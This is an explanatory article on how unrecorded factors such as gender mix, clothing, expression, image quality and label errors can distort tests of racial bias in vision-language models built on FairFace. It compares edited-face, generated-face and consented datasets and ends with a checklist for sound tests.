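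| Perceived race | Full release, male only | Full release, female only | Equal draw, male only | Equal draw, female only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| White | 19.0% | 19.1% | 14.1% | 14.5% |
| Latino | 14.4% | 16.4% | 13.2% | 15.5% |
| East Asian | 13.4% | 15.1% | 13.3% | 15.4% |
| Indian | 13.8% | 14.5% | 13.8% | 14.9% |
| Black | 13.3% | 15.0% | 13.3% | 15.4% |
| Southeast Asian | 12.3% | 12.8% | 13.9% | 14.8% |
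| Middle Eastern | 13.9% | 7.1% | 18.4% | 9.6% |

Drawing equal numbers from each race corrects for the unequal group sizes, but the Middle Eastern share still varies from 9.6% to 18.4% depending on the gender of the faces the model returns. In the healthcare study, women made up almost 96% of the average top 100 for "nurse", so a model whose ranking did not depend on race would return about seven Middle Eastern faces from the full release. This is half the equal share that Siddiqui and colleagues treat as ideal.

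A shift of four faces in a hundred is about one standard deviation, so it would not stand out in a single list. But the shift recurs for every job with the same gender skew, and averaging over many such jobs makes it look more certain.

But gender can't explain the main surgeon result. Indian faces would make up 13.8% to 14.5% of a race-blind model's list, whatever its mix of men and women, but they made up 32.5% in the study. Black faces would make up 13.3% to 15.0%, about twice the study's 6.75%.

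Age could have a larger effect, because groups can differ more in their proportion of older people than in their proportion of men. If 8% of one group and 4% of the other six were over 60, a model that picked only people over 60 for "judge" would take 25% of its faces from the first group. Only about 4% of FairFace's released faces are over 60, so a difference of a few hundred photographs between groups could produce a similar skew.

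### Clothes, smiles and picture quality

FairFace records gender and age, but not dress, headwear, hairstyle, expression, lighting or sharpness. Sampling by country may have made any of these unrecorded features correlate with race.

The answers that Desai and colleagues collected are good evidence that the crops contain cues such as clothing and hair. LLaVA-1.5-7B labelled one person a homemaker, citing a pink shirt and a pink hat, and another a musician, citing dreadlocks and the man's expression. Other answers mentioned turbans and hijabs. These reasons may be rationalisations, so we can't tell from them how much the clothes affected the labels, but they do show that models can recognise clothes and hair in the crops.

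Hausladen and colleagues used 18,000 computer-generated faces in which researchers had changed one feature at a time. They measured how each change affected how closely CLIP matched the face with words for traits such as warmth and competence. Changing how much a face smiled affected the scores more than changing its age did, and lighting had about as much effect as age. Replacing one invented person with another of the same race and gender had the largest effect.

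The effect of smiling also differed between groups. Frowning Black women had the weakest match with competence of any group, and Black women with the broadest smiles had the strongest. Two researchers using the same model and the same number of faces could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one used photographs of mostly serious Black women and the other used photographs of mostly smiling ones.

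Picture quality could also affect which labels a model gives each group. If web pictures captioned "suspect" are often blurred stills from security cameras, a model trained on them could learn to link blur with crime. It would then give crime labels more often to whichever group had the blurriest photographs. In FairFace, blur could come from enlarging small faces or from poorer cameras.

None of the studies on FairFace gives the size of this effect, but face recognition, where software decides whether two photographs show the same person, offers a useful comparison. Wu and Bowyer (2023), in *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, examined three datasets balanced by number of people or photographs. The faces varied greatly in brightness, and nobody had controlled the angle of the head.

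Wu and Bowyer then built a new set from photographs with similar brightness, head angle and quality, after removing many pictures filed under the wrong person. With one of the older sets, the software mistook two Asian women for the same person 53 times as often as it mistook two White men. With the new set, the ratio fell to 16. For Black women, it fell only from 36 to 30. This suggests that poorly controlled images can greatly exaggerate one group's gap while barely affecting another's, though the two sets also contain different people, so picture quality may not explain the whole change.

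### Is a turban a confound?

A confound is something other than race that differs between race groups and could cause the skew in the model's outputs. Blur clearly qualifies, and so does a stethoscope, because it is evidence of the person's job. A turban is harder to classify, since many people treat it as a sign of the wearer's race or religion.

The psychology paper *Looking the Part* (Freeman, Penner and colleagues, 2011) tested how clothes affect the race that people see in a face. Participants saw computer-blended faces on a 13-step scale from White to Black, dressed either for business or as janitors, and had to call each one White or Black. For the most ambiguous face, the results imply that janitor's clothes raised the odds of "Black" by about 20% in one experiment and 30% in another. If 65% of people would call a face Black in a suit, about 70% would call it Black in janitor's clothes.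 Even when participants chose the other answer, their hand on the mouse veered slightly towards the race that the clothes suggested.

FairFace's annotators may have responded to clothes in the same way. If so, they labeled some ambiguous faces White partly because the person wore a suit, and a model that responds only to suits would appear to link White people with executive jobs. The effect is probably small, because clothes had little influence on how people categorized faces that were clearly Black or White. It could be larger for groups such as Latino, a label on which annotators often disagree.

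Researchers often draw causal diagrams with sex in one box and its effects in others. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) objects that social relations and meanings partly make up a group such as women, so they can't all be treated as separate effects of sex. On this view, a model that responds badly to turbans is already treating a group badly, and a test that removes every turban would not detect this.

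Whether to control for turbans depends on the purpose of the test. A researcher who wants to know whether facial features alone change a model's answer should hold headwear constant. A researcher who wants to know whether Sikh men will get worse results from an image search should keep turbans in the images, because men who wear them will have them on in their photographs. Reporting results with and without headwear helps in either case.

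### Wrong race labels

Errors in the race labels usually make a skew look smaller. Suppose a fraction e of the faces in the results have the wrong label, and the errors are spread evenly over the other six groups. A group whose correct share is p will appear to have the share

$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,\frac{1-p}{6}$$

If 20% of labels were wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the other six groups, a true share of 32.5% would be measured as about 28%, and a true share of 5.5% as about 7.6%. The errors pull both shares towards one-seventh. The Indian share of 32.5% for surgeons was itself measured, so at this error rate the true share would be about 38%.

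Perceived race has no answer key, so the best substitute for a "correct" label is the one most viewers would choose. The two annotators in the study by Girrbach and colleagues had an agreement score of 0.65, which means they chose the same label about 70% of the time if the groups were similar in size. If their mistakes were independent and spread evenly, each annotator would be wrong about 17% of the time. FairFace's three-worker vote and manual checks probably keep its overall error rate below 20%.

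The labeling mistakes are not spread evenly across groups. The two annotators often disagreed about whether a face was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about whether it was East Asian or Southeast Asian. Suppose a model's top 100 has 30 Latino faces and 5 White ones, and a quarter of the faces in each of these two groups have the other group's label. The researcher would count about 24 Latino and 11 White faces. White people would seem slightly underrepresented, when they actually have about a third of an equal share, which is about 14 faces.

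Label errors can also create a skew if they depend on the same cues as the model's scores, as in the suit example. Adding more annotators would not fix this, since they could all be responding to the suit.

### Why an even result can mislead

Equal results across races are weaker evidence of fairness than they seem, because a confound in the images can cancel out a model's bias. Suppose a model choosing from the equal draw from FairFace picks only male faces for a job, and picks Middle Eastern men at about three-quarters of the rate for other men. Middle Eastern faces would still get 14.3% of the places, an equal share, because the larger number of Middle Eastern men in the draw would offset the model's bias against them.

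Opposite skews for men and women can also cancel out. In a set balanced on both race and gender, Black men and Black women should each get about seven of the top 100 places. If a model returned 12 Black men and two Black women for "security guard", the total of 14 would look fair.

Hausladen and colleagues may have found a case where uncontrolled variation in FairFace hides a bias. In the generated faces, CLIP's match between Black women and words for competence fell steeply with age. When they repeated the analysis on 38,744 FairFace photographs of adults, this pattern was no longer clear, and the race and gender groups overlapped much more. They attribute this to expression, lighting and head angle, which vary freely in FairFace.

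Random variation can't be the whole explanation, though, because most of it should average out over thousands of photographs. Either the cues differ systematically between groups or CLIP responds differently to generated faces, but the study doesn't show which.

Small tests can miss real differences between groups because they include too few faces. If a model gives a label to 10% of one group and 20% of another, a test with 30 faces per group would fail to find a statistically significant difference about four times in five. Even results on one task are also weak evidence about other tasks, since the direction of a model's skew can change with the words tested.

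### Matching the photographs

The easiest remedy is to reweight the faces. To make each gender count for half of the Middle Eastern group, a researcher would give each female face a weight of about 1.6 and each male face a weight of 0.7. This keeps every photograph and loses little precision. Reweighting fails for rare combinations, however. Each of the 22 Middle Eastern women over 70 would have to count as 31 people for their group to reach an even share of the training images, so one unusual photograph could change the result.

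Matched sampling avoids large weights by keeping the same number of faces from each combination of attributes. Matching on race and gender would leave 39,858 of the 86,744 training images. Matching on all nine age bands too would leave only 2,772, because no combination can keep more images than the smallest one has. Merging age bands keeps more images. So does leaving out the oldest people, but then the test no longer covers them.

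Neither method controls for attributes that have no label. Software can estimate brightness, sharpness or whether someone is smiling, and researchers can match on those estimates, but the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Kärkkäinen and Joo cite the view that it is "infeasible to balance across all possible co-occurrences" of attributes, except in a laboratory. Matching on more attributes also means discarding more photographs. Wu and Bowyer had about 1.29 million after their first quality checks and kept 177,227, and they left out older people because too few remained.

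### Comparing crops

A researcher can run the same test on FairFace's narrow and wide crops. If the skew is much larger with the wide crop, clothes or surroundings are probably contributing. Both crops show the same people with the same race labels, so this comparison is cleaner than switching to another dataset.

Comparing the two crops can't rule out the influence of cues that appear in both, such as glasses, a headscarf, make-up or a smile. The crops also differ in how large and sharp the face appears, so a change in the result isn't always due to the background. Covering the face and leaving the rest visible would be a useful extra check. If the skew remains, the face is not needed to produce it.

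### Changing only the face

Edited pairs come closer to an experiment, because the same photograph appears with faces of different races. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, released in January 2026, used 48 source photographs, eight for each of six jobs: chief executive, doctor, cook, nurse, teacher and lawyer. A Google image editor changed the face in each photograph to match each combination of five races and two genders, with instructions to keep the clothes, pose, background, lighting and expression the same. This produced a set of 480 images called FOCUS.

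The researchers tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, in three ways. They showed two versions of the same photograph and asked which person seemed richer, better educated or more comfortable to approach for directions. They also showed a single image and asked for a salary band or level of education. Finally, they paired each image with 50 short biographies for the job and asked the model to recommend a salary. They never asked the models to guess an occupation, so the study tests judgements about pay, education and safety, not links between race and jobs.

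Race still mattered when only the face changed. In income comparisons, models often favoured White men and rarely chose Black women. For Gemini, one group won more than 90% of the time in 79% of the pairings between groups. However, the prompt told the models to approximate how people might judge by appearance, even if this reflected stereotypes. This is good evidence that the models have learned the stereotypes, but weaker evidence that they would apply them unprompted. The paper reports that the results were stable under other wordings of the prompt.

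The salary tasks did not include that instruction, which makes their results more convincing. Most non-White groups got lower salary bands than White people. The recommended salaries also changed with the face, even when the biography and the rest of the photograph stayed the same. The gaps were largest for chief executives. For some other jobs, the order of the races changed or reversed.

The researchers also compared FOCUS with the ordinary photographs from VisBias, which differ in clothes and setting as well as in the person. The table shows how far Gemini's answers for each race departed from its answers overall. The numbers are divergence scores on the paper's own scale, where 0 means no difference:

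| Race | Salary, ordinary photos | Salary, edited faces | Education, ordinary photos | Education, edited faces |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| White | 6.8 | 2.6 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Black | 19.4 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Asian | 12.6 | 3.1 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| Latino | 11.5 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Middle Eastern | 25.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

For salary, every race difference was smaller with the edited faces, and the difference for Middle Eastern faces was about 12 times smaller. For education, three of the five differences were larger. This fits the idea that uncontrolled photographs can both exaggerate and hide an effect of race. The two sets contain different people, so the comparison can't show exactly how much the clothes and settings contributed.

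The choice of question also made a large difference. When Llama-3.2 compared people's education, only 1% of the pairings between groups were nearly certain, but when it compared their income, 63% were. A researcher who asked only about education could have concluded that Llama had fairly mild preferences.

Editing a face to change its race or gender can change other things too. In about 12% of the images, the expression differed from the usual one for that photograph, though excluding those images hardly changed the results for safety. The editor could also alter hair and accessories where this seemed necessary, and the "Black" or "Asian" faces it produced may themselves be stereotyped. When the gender changed, the new face could clash with the body and clothes. The gender gap in salary bands was 14.8% in images where the gender had changed and 11.2% where it had not, so this clash may have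 slightly widened the overall gap.

The models' answers were also somewhat unstable. In a check on the multiple-choice tasks, flipping a picture from left to right changed the models' choice of salary band 18% of the time. A changed answer after editing one photograph is therefore weak evidence, and researchers need to average over many source photographs. FOCUS has only 48, which limits how far its results apply to other people and settings.

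A researcher could use the same method on FairFace to separate the effect of headwear from that of facial features. They could make four versions of a photograph, with one of two faces, each shown with and without a turban, and compare the scores for "surgeon". This would show whether the turban affects the score in the same way for both faces.

### Generated faces

Computer-generated faces allow finer control because researchers can vary race, age, smile and lighting separately. The set that Hausladen and colleagues used has 100 starting faces, each shown in six combinations of race and gender and in 30 variations. On six common measures of bias, it gave results similar to those for real photographs, which is some evidence that CLIP does not treat generated faces entirely differently from real ones.

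The set covers only Asian, Black and White faces, so it could not have been used to test the low Middle Eastern count for surgeons. Hausladen and colleagues also found small differences in brightness between the race and gender groups. Even generated faces therefore need checking for confounds, and a result from them is more convincing if it also appears in real photographs.

### Photographs taken with consent

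Other datasets improve on FairFace in some respects, but none does in all. WIDER-FAIR is newer but inherits a large White majority from its source collection. The Chicago Face Database controls dress and lighting closely but is much smaller.

Sony AI released FHIBE, an ambitious alternative to FairFace, in November 2025. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The people consented to this use of their photographs, were paid and can withdraw at any time. They reported their own pronouns and ancestry, so annotators did not have to guess them. According to *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), the dataset is meant to test fairness across cameras and environments as well as groups of people, and its labels include lighting,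 pose and hairstyle.

Labels for features other than race, such as how much of the body is visible, can change how an accuracy gap is interpreted. Software for detecting people did better on darker skin in FHIBE but better on lighter skin in FACET, another image collection. Xiang and colleagues found that one detector's accuracy depended on how much of the body was visible. Among photographs showing most of the body, accuracy did not differ significantly by skin tone. Looking only at those photographs reduces the sample, which makes significance harder to reach, but hidden body parts plausibly explain much of the gap. FairFace has no labels that would allow this check.

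Xiang and colleagues also asked BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, what the people in FHIBE's photographs did for a living. Some answers were harmless, such as "teacher", but others, such as "drug dealer" and "thief", followed stereotypes about gender and ancestry. The photographs show clothes and surroundings as well as faces, so these answers don't isolate the effect of the face. Researchers can use FHIBE's cropped faces for a closer comparison with FairFace.

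Its main drawback for a ranking test is its regional imbalance. About 45% of the photographs come from Africa and 41% from Asia and Oceania, but only 4% from Europe. It also averages about six photographs per person, so one person could take several places in a top 100 unless the researcher keeps only one picture of each person. Self-reported ancestry is more respectful than a guess, but it may differ from the race that other people, or a model, would infer from the face.

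Obtaining consent is also expensive. The project spent about $308,500 on collecting 28,703 photographs and around $450,000 on checking, legal work and software. This is roughly $74 for each photograph in the released set, excluding the researchers' time. At that rate, a set as large as FairFace would cost millions of dollars, though later projects could reuse some of the work.

### A checklist for a sound test

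1. Decide whether the test concerns facial features alone or everything that people use to judge race, including hair and headwear.
2. Draw equal numbers from each combination of race, gender and broad age group, and publish the number in each.
3. Check whether the groups differ in brightness, sharpness, expression, dress or headwear.
4. Compare narrow and wide crops of the same faces.
5. Try several wordings for each job, along with a neutral phrase such as "photo of a person".
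6. Report men and women of each race separately, with margins of error.
7. Ask new annotators to label the highest-ranked faces and a random sample, without telling them which is which.
8. Repeat the main result with edited faces and with photographs from another source.
9. Publish the even results as well as the skewed ones, and limit the conclusion to the models, jobs and groups tested.
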